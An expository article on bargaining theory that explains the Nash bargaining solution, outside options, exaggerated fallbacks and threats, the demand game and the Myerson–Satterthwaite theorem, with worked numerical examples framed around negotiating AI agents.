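# Exaggerated threats and brinkmanship in bargaining among AI agents, and the risk of stalemate

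## What is a disagreement payoff, and why would an agent misstate it?

Bargaining arises when two or more agents could all gain from a deal but want different deals. For example, two companies may divide the profits of a joint venture, a union and an employer may settle a wage, or two programs that act for different owners may divide the running time of a shared machine. An agent's disagreement payoff is what it gets if the bargaining ends without a deal. This payoff matters even when the talks succeed, because the better an agent would do without a deal, the more it can hold out for. Each agent therefore has a reason to overstate its disagreement payoff, or to threaten to harm the other if there is no deal. It may also deliberately create a risk of disaster that lasts until one side gives way, a tactic called brinkmanship. These tactics can win an agent a larger share, but they can also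 prevent a deal that both agents wanted, and if an agent carries out a destructive threat, the damage may far exceed the value of the deal.

### Nash's bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave the problem its standard form, which has two parts. The first is the set of feasible deals. Each deal is a pair of payoffs (u1, u2), expressed in utility, a numerical scale that ranks outcomes and lotteries over outcomes. The agents can use a lottery to choose between any two deals, so every point on the straight line between two feasible points is also feasible (the set is convex). The second part is the disagreement point (d1, d2), the pair of disagreement payoffs. Nash set both of these payoffs to zero, so his numbers measure gains over having no deal. Later presentations, such as the graduate lecture slides *ECO2030* (Osborne, 2018), usually write the disagreement point explicitly.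 The bargaining range is the set of deals that give every agent at least its disagreement payoff.

Nash did not model offers and counter-offers. He asked what a sensible outcome would have to look like and showed that only one rule fits. In Osborne's version the rule has to satisfy four axioms:

- Efficiency: the agents do not settle on a deal if another feasible deal would give both of them more.
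- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both agents get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: a change in the units or the zero point of an agent's utility scale does not change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals that the agents would not have chosen become unavailable, the agents still choose the same deal.

Only the Nash bargaining solution meets all four conditions. It picks the deal in the bargaining range that maximises the product (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2). The proof sets the disagreement point to zero and rescales the utilities so that this deal is at (1, 1). No feasible deal can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the agents and has one side on the line u1 +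 u2 = 2. If the square were the feasible set, the rule would have to pick (1, 1) by efficiency and symmetry. The real set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so the rule must also pick (1, 1) there by independence of irrelevant alternatives. By scale invariance, it picks the same deal in the original units.

In Nash's example, two people trade goods without using money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, and each puts his own value on every item. If they disagree, each keeps his things. In the solution, Bill trades everything except the box for everything except Jack's hat, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. The solution isn't meant to equalize these gains, which can't be meaningfully compared because each man's utility has its own scale.

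The case that matters most for what follows is simpler. Let two agents divide a pie of size 1, and let each agent's payoff equal its share. If agent 1 gets x1, agent 2 gets 1 − x1, and the product to maximise is

(x1 − d1)(1 − x1 − d2).

Its slope in x1 is 1 + d1 − d2 − 2x1, which reaches zero at

x1 = (1 + d1 − d2)/2.

Agent 2 gets the rest, x2 = (1 + d2 − d1)/2. Equivalently, x1 = d1 + (1 − d1 − d2)/2. The term in brackets is the surplus, the amount that a deal adds to the sum of the disagreement payoffs. So each agent receives what it would have had without a deal, plus half the surplus. Nash likewise noted that in bargains in money, both sides make the same profit.

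If d = (0.2, 0.1), the surplus is 0.7, and splitting it equally gives agent 1 a total of 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55 and agent 2 a total of 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45. Any split that gives agent 1 between 0.2 and 0.9 leaves neither agent worse off than no deal, and the agents' claims about d determine where in that range they end up.

### Deadlock and outside options

It is not obvious which number to use for d. A union on strike has at least two fallbacks: what its members live on during the strike, and what they would earn if they quit and took jobs elsewhere. Economists commonly put the second figure into Nash's formula. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed why that can be a mistake. They modelled agents who take turns making offers and have one of two reasons to settle: impatience, or the risk that the talks break down. In both models the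 outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the impatience or risk becomes very small, provided the disagreement point is chosen to fit the agents' reason for settling.

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a later survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), distinguishes three ways in which talks can fail. The agents may refuse each other's offers forever, in which case both get zero. An outside event may end the talks, giving agent i a breakdown payoff bi. Or an agent may leave for its outside option, the best thing available to it elsewhere. The first two together determine the disagreement point. If breakdown occurs at a rate λ per unit of time and agent i discounts the future at rate ρi, the disagreement payoff in Nash's formula is λbi/(λ + ρi). This is close to bi when breakdown is the main worry and close to zero when delay is. With b = (0.2, 0.1) and all three rates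 equal, the disagreement point is (0.1, 0.05) and agent 1's share falls from 0.55 to 0.525.

The outside option, by contrast, affects the deal only if it exceeds what the agent would get by staying. Suppose that endless deadlock is worth nothing to either agent and both are equally patient, so they split the pie in half. Outside options of 0.2 and 0.1 change nothing, because both agents do better with 0.5. If agent 1's outside option rises to 0.6, agent 1 gets 0.6 and agent 2 gets 0.4. Putting 0.6 and 0.1 into the split formula as disagreement payoffs would wrongly predict 0.75 for agent 1. If both outside options exceed 0.5, the agents part without a deal.

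*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) gives some laboratory support to the prediction that outside options are irrelevant unless a bargainer would actually take them. The prediction did well against the conventional method. But it depends on the assumption that an agent can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, which always gives the other side a last chance to persuade it to stay. The 1989 survey notes that if an agent can leave right after the other refuses its offer, as on a telephone call, several outcomes become possible, and in some of them the threat to leave works.

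This distinction affects which exaggerations are worth making. Any exaggeration the other side believes changes the deal if the split formula applies to the fallback. If the fallback is an outside option, an agent that would get 0.5 anyway gains nothing by raising its claim from 0.2 to 0.4. It has to claim more than 0.5 and be believed.

### Two exaggerations and two ways to fail

In the split formula, agent 1's share rises with d1 and falls with d2, so it would like to misstate both. With an overstated fallback, it claims that its own disagreement payoff is higher than it is, for example by inventing a rival offer or claiming patience it doesn't have. With an overstated harm, it claims that it would push the other agent's disagreement payoff lower than it really would. The other agent could in principle check a claim about the fallback, because it concerns agent 1's present circumstances.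 A claim about harm may be impossible to check until the talks fail, because it concerns what agent 1 would do afterward.

Nash's 1950 model rules out false fallbacks by assuming that each person fully knows the other's preferences, and it rules out threats by assuming that neither can affect the other's well-being without consent. He dropped the second assumption three years later. In his threat game, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe it, each agent first announces what it will do if there is no agreement, and those announcements fix the disagreement point for the bargaining that follows. Because the split depends only on the difference d1 − d2, an agent can gain from a threat that would hurt itself if it would hurt the other more. If the disagreement point starts at (0.2, 0.1) and agent 1 threatens an action that would lower its own payoff by 0.1 and agent 2's by 0.3, the disagreement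 point moves to (0.1, −0.2) and agent 1's share rises from 0.55 to 0.65. Agents cannot bluff in Nash's game because their threats are binding. An agent can overstate the harm it would do once it can announce such an action without having to carry it out.

A stalemate, bargaining that ends without a deal, can happen for two reasons. The first is that no feasible agreement exists, because the bargaining range is empty at the true disagreement payoffs. If agent 1 would really get 0.6 elsewhere and agent 2 would really get 0.5, no division of a pie of size 1 satisfies both. Honesty would not change this, and both do better to part. The second is a missed agreement, in which the agents fail to reach a deal even though the bargaining range is not empty. If two agents with true payoffs of 0.2 and 0.1 insist on 0.6 and 0.5, they also part without a deal, but they lose a surplus of 0.7. An observer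 who sees only the claims cannot tell the two cases apart, and often the agents cannot either.

Most stalemates do limited damage because both sides get their disagreement payoffs and lose, at most, the surplus from an agreement. A stalemate is catastrophic when an agent carries out a destructive threat or when a risk that the agents share comes true. In the threat example, if the talks simply fail, the agents get 0.2 and 0.1, a total of 0.3. If agent 1 carries out its threat, the total falls to −0.1, which is worse than if they had never met. This can happen even when no feasible agreement existed, so an empty bargaining range is harmless only if no agent has made a threat.

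### Earlier work on artificial agents

Computer scientists who wrote negotiation rules for programs with different owners found the same incentive well before anyone ran bargaining experiments on language models. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, a 1990s paper by Zlotkin and Rosenschein, considers agents whose goals are public but whose valuation of those goals is private. For example, two vehicles approaching a narrow bridge from opposite ends each know what the other wants, but not how long the other would wait. Before negotiating, each agent declares the most work it would accept to reach its goal. The mechanism then divides the work of a joint plan so as to maximise the product of the declared gains.

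Under these rules, an agent that pretends to care little about its goal is assigned less of the work. Understating the value of a deal has the same effect as overstating the fallback, because Nash's product uses only the difference between the two. Suppose that the joint plan takes 10 units of work, which the agents can divide as they like, and that each agent's goal is actually worth 8 units of work to it. Honest agents do 5 units each and gain 3 each. If only agent 2 lies and declares a worth of 2, the declared worths add up to exactly the work required, so agent 1 does 8 units and gains nothing, while agent 2 does 2 and gains 6. If both declare 2, the plan appears to require more work than it is worth, and the agents miss an agreement that would have gained them 6 in total.

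Zlotkin and Rosenschein compared two ways of handling low declarations, both based on an agent's stand-alone cost, the publicly known cost of reaching its goal by itself. Their strict mechanism ends the talks if both agents declare worths below their stand-alone costs, while their tolerant mechanism lets the talks continue. If the stand-alone cost is 9 for each agent in the example, the strict rule prevents a deal even between honest agents, who declare 8. The tolerant rule allows that deal but leaves each agent with an incentive to declare 2. This dilemma disappears when each agent could profitably reach its goal alone. Each then declares exactly its stand-alone cost, because an agent that declared less would give the other the right to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Both agents still understate their worth, but the public stand-alone cost limits how far they gain by doing so, and they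 reach an agreement.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers parties bargaining over a machine rather than machines bargaining with each other. Two companies or two states might build one powerful AI system to serve them both, and would have to agree on how much weight it gives to each side's interests. If they cannot agree, each may build its own, which between states could mean an arms race that leaves less time to make the systems safe. Critch worked out what the jointly owned system must do if no other policy is to be better for both parties. Some policies that meet this condition would still leave a party worse off than its best alternative to a deal. A method that corrects for this has to learn what the alternatives are, which again gives a party an incentive to misreport. One party, Alice, may exaggerate her alternative so that Bob will "sweeten the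 deal" with more weight for her interests. She may also exaggerate how strongly the machine's decisions affect her. Critch left honest reporting as an open problem, ranking it fifth in a list of six ordered from easiest to hardest.

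## What does exaggeration gain, and when does it destroy the deal?

Exaggeration gets an agent a larger share if the other agent believes it and there is still room for a deal. The split formula shows how much larger. In the earlier example, with a pie of size 1 and true disagreement payoffs of 0.2 and 0.1, honest agents split the pie 0.55 to 0.45. Suppose now that each agent believes whatever the other claims.

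### One agent exaggerates

If agent 1 overstates its fallback as 0.4, its share rises to (1 + 0.4 − 0.1)/2 = 0.65. The apparent surplus, which the agents calculate from the claims, shrinks from 0.7 to 0.5. If agent 1 is honest about its own fallback but claims that it would push agent 2 down to −0.3, its share rises to (1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.75 and the apparent surplus grows to 1.1. In both cases agent 1 gains half of the overstatement. It gains 0.1 by overstating its fallback by 0.2, and 0.2 by overstating the harm by 0.4.

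The two lies have opposite effects on the bargaining range. An overstated fallback narrows it, because agent 1 appears to need at least 0.4 and so seems unwilling to accept some deals that it would really take. If it claims 0.9, the only deal left gives it 0.9 and agent 2 0.1. If it claims more than that, no deal seems possible and the agents fail to agree, even though a deal would have been worth 0.7 to them. An overstated harm widens the range, because agent 2 will accept deals it would otherwise refuse. Once agent 1 claims that agent 2 would get less than −0.6, the formula gives agent 2 less than the 0.1 it would have had by calling the bluff. At −0.8, agent 2 gives up the whole pie.

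So overstating a fallback can prevent a deal, while overstating a threatened harm makes a deal look more urgent. The danger in overstating the harm is that the talks may still fail for some other reason, and agent 1 may then carry out its threat. If doing so doesn't reduce agent 1's own payoff, the agents end up with 0.2 and −0.3. Their combined payoff is then 1.1 lower than with a deal, whereas in an ordinary stalemate it would be 0.7 lower.

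An agent may want to exaggerate even if it knows that this could wreck the talks. Suppose that claiming 0.4 causes the talks to fail with probability q. Agent 1 then expects 0.65(1 − q) + 0.2q, which is more than the 0.55 it gets by being honest as long as q is below 2/9, or about 22%. At q = 20%, exaggerating raises agent 1's expected payoff by only 0.01, to 0.56, but lowers agent 2's from 0.45 to 0.30.

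### Both agents exaggerate

If both agents exaggerate by the same amount, their lies offset each other because the difference between their claims stays the same. With claims of 0.5 and 0.4, they still get 0.55 and 0.45, but the apparent surplus falls to 0.1. If each then adds another 0.1, their claims total 1.1, more than the 1 available, and they miss the deal.

The range looks empty whenever the overstatements, which total 0.8 in this example, exceed the true surplus. Deals with a small surplus are therefore the easiest to lose. If the true payoffs were 0.5 and 0.4, the agents would miss an agreement once their overstatements totaled more than 0.1.

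Overstated harms also cancel out. If agent 1 claims that agent 2 would get −0.3, and agent 2 claims that agent 1 would get −0.2, the split is again 0.55 to 0.45. The apparent surplus is now 1.5, so the bargaining range has not shrunk. But if the talks fail and both agents carry out their threats, their payoffs add up to −0.5.

### The reporting game

Agents who know each other well will not believe every claim. Suppose each agent knows the other's true disagreement payoff, but they have handed the decision to a program that lacks this information. Each agent reports a disagreement payoff, and the program applies the split formula to the reports. If the reports add up to more than 1, there is no deal and each agent gets its true disagreement payoff.

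If agent 2 reports c, agent 1's share rises with its own report until the two reports add up to 1. Agent 1's best reply is therefore to report 1 − c, as long as that exceeds its true fallback. No apparent surplus is then left to split, so each agent gets exactly what it reported, and the reports function as demands rather than as information about fallbacks.

The agents are now in effect playing the demand game that Nash (1953) set out in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. In this game, two players simultaneously name the payoffs they want. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what it named. Otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs. The game has too many equilibria, meaning pairs of demands at which neither player can gain by changing only its own. In the example, every division that gives agent 1 between 0.2 and 0.9 is an equilibrium, including reports of 0.55 and 0.45 and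 reports of 0.3 and 0.7.

All of those equilibria are efficient, but there is also an inefficient one, in which both agents demand the most they could get and end up with their disagreement payoffs. Anbarci, Rong and Roy call this the chilling-effect equilibrium in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*. If agent 2 reports 1, agent 1 can get a deal only by reporting 0 and receiving nothing. Agent 1 prefers its fallback of 0.2, so it may as well report 1 too.

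Honesty is not an equilibrium, because the best reply to an honest report of 0.1 is 0.9, and to an honest report of 0.2 it is 0.8. If each agent expects the other to be honest and makes its best reply, the reports add up to 1.7 and they lose the deal. To avoid this, the agents have to settle on the same efficient equilibrium, but they disagree about which one is best.

Agents may also randomise their reports. Suppose each agent reports either 0.3 or 0.7. If both report 0.3, they share the remaining 0.4 and get 0.5 each. If both report 0.7, they get only their fallbacks. In one equilibrium, agent 1 reports 0.7 half the time and agent 2 does so two thirds of the time. Neither could do better with any other report, but they fail to reach a deal one time in three. Their expected payoffs are about 0.37 and 0.40, less than each would get if both reported honestly. So agents can miss an agreement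 even when neither has any private information.

This game is harsh because incompatible reports end the talks. Binmore and colleagues point out that commitments would have the same effect in ordinary bargaining. If one player could commit itself to holding out for a share a, the other could do no better than commit itself to 1 − a, so almost any split could result. Like the economist Thomas Schelling, they doubt that players can usually bind themselves this way, but in the reporting game the program binds them.

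### Nash's smoothing argument

Nash tried to reduce the many equilibria to one by changing the game slightly. In the original game, each player gets only its fallback if the demands exceed the pie by any amount. Nash supposed instead that the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors* (Van Essen, 2014) describes a version in which compatible demands still always succeed, but the probability of agreement falls quickly towards zero as the demands move further beyond compatibility.

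The effect is easy to derive for the pie. Let h be the probability of agreement, and let it depend only on the sum of the demands x1 and x2. Agent i then expects

di + (xi − di)h.

If an agent raises its demand xi slightly, it gets more when there is an agreement, which raises its expected payoff at a rate of h, the probability of agreement. It also makes agreement less likely, which lowers its expected payoff by xi − di times the rate at which h falls. In equilibrium the two effects balance for each agent. Since h and the rate at which it falls are the same for both agents, their gains over their disagreement payoffs, xi − di, must also be equal. As the uncertainty shrinks, the sum of their demands approaches 1, which leaves only the split of 0.55 and 0.45, the Nash bargaining solution.

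An agent that gains more from a deal has more reason to avoid endangering it. At a split of 0.7 to 0.3, agent 1 gets 0.5 more than it would without a deal, while agent 2 gets only 0.2 more. Agent 2 can therefore push for a larger share at a risk of breakdown that agent 1 would want to avoid.

Suppose two demands that together exceed the pie by e succeed with probability exp(−50e²), which is about 61% for an excess of 0.1. In the only equilibrium, agent 1 demands about 0.564 and agent 2 about 0.464, and they reach a deal about 96% of the time. Both demands are far above the honest reports of 0.2 and 0.1, but the outcome is close to what honest reports would have produced, so neither agent gains much by exaggerating.

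It is doubtful that this reassuring argument applies to most real bargaining. Van Essen notes that Nash's own version was informal. Abreu and Pearce worked out his suggestion for choosing among the equilibria only in 2015, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*. An older objection, which Van Essen traces to Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book on game theory, is that the uncertainty seems tailored to the demand game. If the agents demand 1.03 in total and both get what they asked for, the pie must have been bigger than they thought or somebody else must have made up the difference. Anbarci and colleagues observe that real negotiations don't always allow for either.

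Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, reaches a similar result with a more natural story. Each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk that the talks break down. In the only equilibrium, the players split the surplus evenly, except that a more risk-averse player gets less.

Other kinds of uncertainty lead to other outcomes. In the model of Anbarci and colleagues, if the players make incompatible demands, an arbiter may step in and impose one of them. The players believe that the arbiter favours player 1 with probability q. As the chance of arbitration becomes very small, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution if q is one half. Otherwise it approaches a weighted version, which gives player 1 a fraction q of the surplus when the players are dividing a pie. With q = 0.7 in the running example, agent 1 would get 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.69.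 That is 0.14 more than it would get with q = 0.5, even though the arbiter almost never steps in, and it is a larger gain than agent 1 made by overstating its fallback as 0.4.

Smoothing also doesn't always remove the equilibria without a deal. Van Essen considers a buyer and a seller who trade through an intermediary, such as a computer program, that reports each price with a random error of at most z. They trade in only one equilibrium, which approaches an even split as z shrinks. If the object is worth 1 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, and z is 0.1, the buyer bids about 0.56 and the seller asks about 0.44 to leave a margin for errors, but they still fail to trade about 7% of the time. In other equilibria, the seller asks for so much and the buyer offers so little that no error could lead to a trade, and neither can gain by changing only their own price. These equilibria disappear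 only if every pair of demands has some chance of succeeding, as in the exponential example above.

### Lying about preferences

Agents can also misreport how much they value the deals themselves. The Nash bargaining solution gives a smaller share to a risk-averse agent, one whose utility rises more and more slowly as its share grows (a concave utility function). Suppose that agent 1 values a share x at √x, agent 2 values its share at face value, and both get nothing without a deal. The solution maximizes the product of their utilities, √x(1 − x), so agent 1 gets 1/3. If agent 1 pretends to value its share at face value too, it gets 1/2.

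Crawford and Varian (1979) studied agents who can lie about their risk aversion when dividing a single good. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) reports their result that each agent should claim to be as little risk-averse as possible, whatever the other claims. If both do so, they share the good equally. They always reach a deal, even if both lie, because everyone knows what each agent gets without one and that each prefers more of the good to less.

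This result depends on limiting which lies agents can tell. Crawford and Varian let them claim to be risk-averse or indifferent to risk, but not to enjoy it. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) removes that limit. In an example equivalent to the one above, many splits then become equilibria, with agent 1 getting anything from a quarter to a half. An agent that can commit to its report first can choose the split that suits it best. If the claims are too greedy, the procedure breaks down, and in Gómez's model a coin toss then decides which agent gets everything. Much as in the reporting game, a ceiling on the possible lies gives both agents an obvious best report, and without it each has to guess how far the other will go.

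When two agents divide several goods and neither knows which bundles the other prefers, there is no single best lie. Sobel (1981) studied the equilibria in which both agents declare linear utilities, that is, fixed rates at which they would exchange one good for another. Sobel found that the resulting divisions are the ones a competitive market would produce if each agent started with half of everything and could not buy more of a good than exists. Kıbrıs, who extended the result to more agents and other starting positions, explains that this happens because both agents declare the same exchange rate in such an equilibrium. That rate works like a market price, and each agent can get at most what it could buy at that price.

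Sobel's result is encouraging because the agents reach an efficient deal despite misreporting their preferences, but it covers only some equilibria. Gómez notes that Sobel also gave an example of an equilibrium without linear declarations, and Kıbrıs warns that outcomes after manipulation may be inefficient. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, two agents who jointly pay for a public good both declare linear utilities and still reach a deal that is inefficient by their true preferences.

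### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, argued in *In the Pareto world liars prosper* that no bargaining rule, Nash's or any other, can remove the incentive to lie if it satisfies two of Nash's axioms, symmetry and efficiency (often called Pareto efficiency).

The proof uses two bargaining problems, with agent 1's payoff first in each pair. In the first problem, the agents can choose among (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.95, 0.95), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55). This problem is symmetric, so the rule must pick (0.95, 0.95). If agent 2 claims that this option is worth only 0.4 to it, the option looks like (0.95, 0.4), and the efficient outcomes seem to lie on two straight lines, one from (0, 1) to (0.95, 0.4) and the other from there to (1, 0). Any point on the first line above (0.95, 0.4) is a lottery between agent 2's favourite outcome and one that is really worth 0.95 to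 it, so agent 2 would gain by lying if the rule picked such a point. To prevent this, the rule must pick a point on the second line.

In the second problem, the options are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.55, 0.55), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). The rule must pick (0.55, 0.55) if both agents are honest. Suppose agent 1 claims that (0.4, 0.6) is worth 0.6 to it and that (0.6, 0.4) is worth 0.95. The problem now looks the same as the first one after agent 2's lie, so the rule must pick the same point. But every point on the line from (0.95, 0.4) to (1, 0) is really worth at least 0.6 to agent 1, which is more than the 0.55 it gets by being honest. Whichever line the rule chooses, one of the agents gains by lying in one of the problems.

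This shows only that an agent can gain from some lie in some situation, and the gain may be small. If the rule in the first problem is the Nash bargaining solution with disagreement payoffs of zero, agent 2's lie raises its true payoff only slightly, from 0.95 to about 0.958. The payoff of agent 1, which is honest, changes much more, falling from 0.95 to about 0.79.

Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, argued that the problem can be much worse. A liar who knows the other agent's preferences can make the Nash bargaining solution pick any outcome that both agents prefer to no deal, by claiming that every other deal is worse for it than no deal. The same approach works if the outcomes include lotteries, though the liar may have to exaggerate further. Fixing the disagreement point independently doesn't help, because the lie is about the value of the deals.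 In the division of a pie, this lie is another form of the best reply from the reporting game. Agent 1 rejects everything below 0.9, and agent 2, if honest, accepts 0.1. Armstrong concluded that if both agents lie this way, they usually end up with no deal.

His later post *Lying in negotiations* extends the result to bargaining rules in general. A liar who knows an honest agent's preferences can get any outcome that the rule would produce for that agent with some possible partner, by pretending to be that partner. One rule under which nobody gains by lying is to pick an agent at random and let it decide everything, because the chosen agent takes what it wants. But in Armstrong's first problem, each agent would expect only 0.5 under this rule, compared with 0.95 from an honest compromise. With the pie, the agent that loses the draw gets nothing, so it would walk away and take its fallback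 unless it had committed to the rule beforehand.

Barzanti and Mastroleo (2018) reach a conclusion similar to Armstrong's, but more formally, in *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods*. They show that if two parties know each other's preferences, any Pareto-efficient negotiation method in a broad class can be manipulated. The settlement may then be efficient for the preferences the parties report but inefficient for the ones they actually hold. Under the Nash bargaining solution, a manipulator can avoid this by choosing lies that leave the set of efficient deals unchanged, but the inefficiency can still occur if the method accepts only certain kinds of reported preferences.

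These arguments depend most on the assumption that the liar is well informed. An agent that doesn't know what the other will accept can't safely demand all but 0.1 of the pie, because if the other's fallback is worth 0.15, the demand ends the talks. Not knowing may therefore make a liar more cautious, but it also means that a moderate exaggeration can destroy a deal by accident. A negotiator also can't count on keeping its preferences hidden. Barzanti and Mastroleo point out that software can learn the other side's preferences during a negotiation, and that a method designed to find efficient deals this way could equally be used to exploit that side.

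## How often do deals fail when each side's fallback is private?

In most bargaining, each agent knows its own disagreement payoff but has only a rough idea of the other's. This private information is called the agent's type. How often exaggeration prevents a deal depends on what the agents believe about each other, but in one standard case simple arithmetic gives the exact frequency.

### The reporting game as a sale

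The reporting game, in which a program applies the split formula to the agents' reports, is the same as a well-known double auction. A seller and a buyer each write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise the seller keeps the object. Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed it in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983).

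To see that the two games are the same, treat agent 1 as the seller. A deal costs it its fallback, d1. Agent 2 is the buyer, and it would let agent 1 have at most 1 − d2 of the pie, because it would rather walk away than keep less than d2. If r1 and r2 are the reports, the games correspond as follows:

| Reporting game | Sale |
|---|---|
| Agent 1's true fallback, d1 | Seller's cost |
| 1 − d2 | Buyer's value |
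| Agent 1's report, r1 | Ask |
| 1 − r2 | Bid |
| Agent 1's share, (1 + r1 − r2)/2 | Price, midway between ask and bid |
| True surplus, 1 − d1 − d2 | Gain from trade |

An overstated fallback is therefore an ask above the seller's cost or a bid below the buyer's value.

### A case with exact numbers

Let each fallback be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other. Both agents know this, and each wants the highest expected payoff. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which each agent's report is a linear function of its true fallback:

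r = 1/4 + (2/3)d.

To check it, suppose that agent 2 follows this rule, so that its report is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1/4 and 11/12. If agent 1 raises its own report by a tiny amount e, its share rises by e/2 whenever they still reach a deal, which has probability (3/2)(3/4 − r1). But with probability (3/2)e, the increase pushes the sum of the reports above 1 and loses a deal. In those cases agent 1 would have received almost exactly r1, so it loses r1 − d1. The gain and the loss balance when

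(3/4 − r1)/2 = r1 − d1,

which gives r1 = 1/4 + (2/3)d1, the same rule that agent 2 follows.

An agent with no fallback reports 0.25, while one with a fallback of 0.6 reports 0.65. Agents with the worst fallbacks exaggerate most because they are the most likely to reach a deal, and so to profit from a higher report. The exaggeration disappears at a fallback of 0.75. Agents with better fallbacks than that never reach a deal, so their reports don't matter.

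In the running example, with fallbacks of 0.2 and 0.1, the agents report about 0.38 and 0.32. They reach a deal and split the pie 0.53 to 0.47, close to the 0.55 to 0.45 split that honest reports would give. With fallbacks of 0.5 and 0.4, they report about 0.58 and 0.52. These add up to more than 1, so the agents reach no deal and lose a surplus of 0.1. In general, the two reports add up to 1/2 + (2/3)(d1 + d2), so the agents reach a deal only if their true fallbacks add up to at most 3/4. They miss every deal with a surplus below 1/4.

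A deal is feasible whenever the fallbacks add up to at most 1, which happens half the time. The agents reach a deal with probability (3/4)²/2 = 9/32, or about 28%. So they miss a feasible deal in 7/32 of all cases, which is 7/16 (about 44%) of the cases where a deal is feasible.

The loss in value is much smaller. The available surplus averages 1/6, counting infeasible deals as zero, and the agents collect an average of 9/64, so they lose 5/32 of the available surplus, or about 16%. The deals they miss would have been worth 0.12 on average, compared with 0.5 for the deals they make.

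### When stalemate does damage

The 16% figure is reassuring only if a failed negotiation does no harm beyond the lost surplus. If a stalemate also destroys something, the damage can be large even when the deal was small. The harm then also depends on how often talks fail, which in this example is 72% of the time.

Suppose that each stalemate also destroys value of 1, as much as the whole pie, for third parties. The agents don't bear this loss, so they have no reason to bargain differently. The average loss from missed agreements rises more than ninefold, from 0.026 to 0.245 per negotiation. Third parties also lose 1 in each of the negotiations where no agreement was feasible, which make up half of the total.

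Agents are more careful if they bear the damage themselves, but not careful enough. Suppose both know that a stalemate would leave each of them worse off by an extra 0.1. The same calculation as before shows that each lowers its report by only 0.05. They now reach a deal if their original fallbacks add up to at most 0.9, and the rate of stalemate falls from 72% to about 60%. But a deal is now better than a stalemate whenever the original fallbacks add up to at most 1.2, so more deals are worth making. Missed agreements therefore become more common, rising from 22% to 27.5% of negotiations, and the average loss from them rises from 0.026 to 0.042.

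This assumes that both agents expect the damage. If each believes the other's threats are bluffs, they report as before, and any real threat adds its full damage to the loss.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

It would be natural to blame the auction's crude rules. The agents make one report each, and the program gives them no chance to try again. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other rules can solve the problem. In the terms used here, they assumed the following:

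- Each agent knows its own fallback but not the other's, and the two fallbacks are statistically independent.
- Each fallback can take any value in some interval, and no part of the interval has zero probability.
- Some pairs of fallbacks leave room for a deal and others do not.
- The agents are risk-neutral, so a sure share is worth as much to them as a gamble with the same average.
- Participation is voluntary. An agent that knows its own fallback takes part only if it expects to do at least as well as without a deal.
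- No outsider adds money.

Under these assumptions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the agents reach a deal exactly when one is feasible.

The proof begins with a simplification called the revelation principle. For any procedure and any equilibrium of it, the agents could instead report their fallbacks to a program that plays each agent's equilibrium strategy for the fallback it reported. If the agents report truthfully, the outcomes are the same, and no agent has a reason to lie, because the program already plays the strategy that is best for its true fallback. The proof therefore only needs to consider procedures in which honesty is an equilibrium.

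The next step is to work out how much an agent must gain to report its fallback honestly. An agent with a fallback of 0.30 could claim 0.31. It would then reach a deal as often as an agent whose fallback really is 0.31, and on the same terms, but it would gain 0.01 more from each deal because it gives up less. The procedure must therefore give it at least that extra gain for reporting 0.30. These extra gains add up as the fallback gets worse.

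In the uniform case, a procedure that never missed a deal would bring agent 1 to an agreement with probability 1 − d1. Adding up the extra gains shows that agent 1 must expect to gain at least (1 − d1)²/2, which is the entire surplus it can expect to create with a randomly chosen partner. The same holds for agent 2, so the procedure would have to give the whole surplus to each agent. On average they would need 1/6 each, but their deals produce only 1/6 in total, so an outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6.

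Some loss is therefore unavoidable, and Myerson and Satterthwaite also found the smallest possible loss. They showed that, in the uniform case, the linear equilibrium of the double auction yields the highest expected surplus of any equilibrium of any voluntary, unsubsidised procedure. They also showed that the deals made under any such procedure must have an average surplus of at least 1/2. The double auction's deals already average exactly 1/2, and the deals it misses have smaller surpluses, so adding any of them would pull the average below the minimum. No such procedure can therefore produce deals more often than the double auction does.

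*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) raises an objection to inefficient procedures in general. If the agents can see that they have missed a deal, they will want to renegotiate, and if they foresee this, they may not accept the procedure in the first place. But the theorem still applies if a second round is added, because the two rounds together form one procedure. Agents who expect another chance also risk less by exaggerating their first claim.

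The theorem depends on its assumptions. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, but this stops working if intermediate values have even a small probability. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse, because a risk-averse agent has more to fear from losing the deal. The theorem also doesn't apply if everyone knows that both sides would gain from a deal, and stalemate can then sometimes be ruled out.

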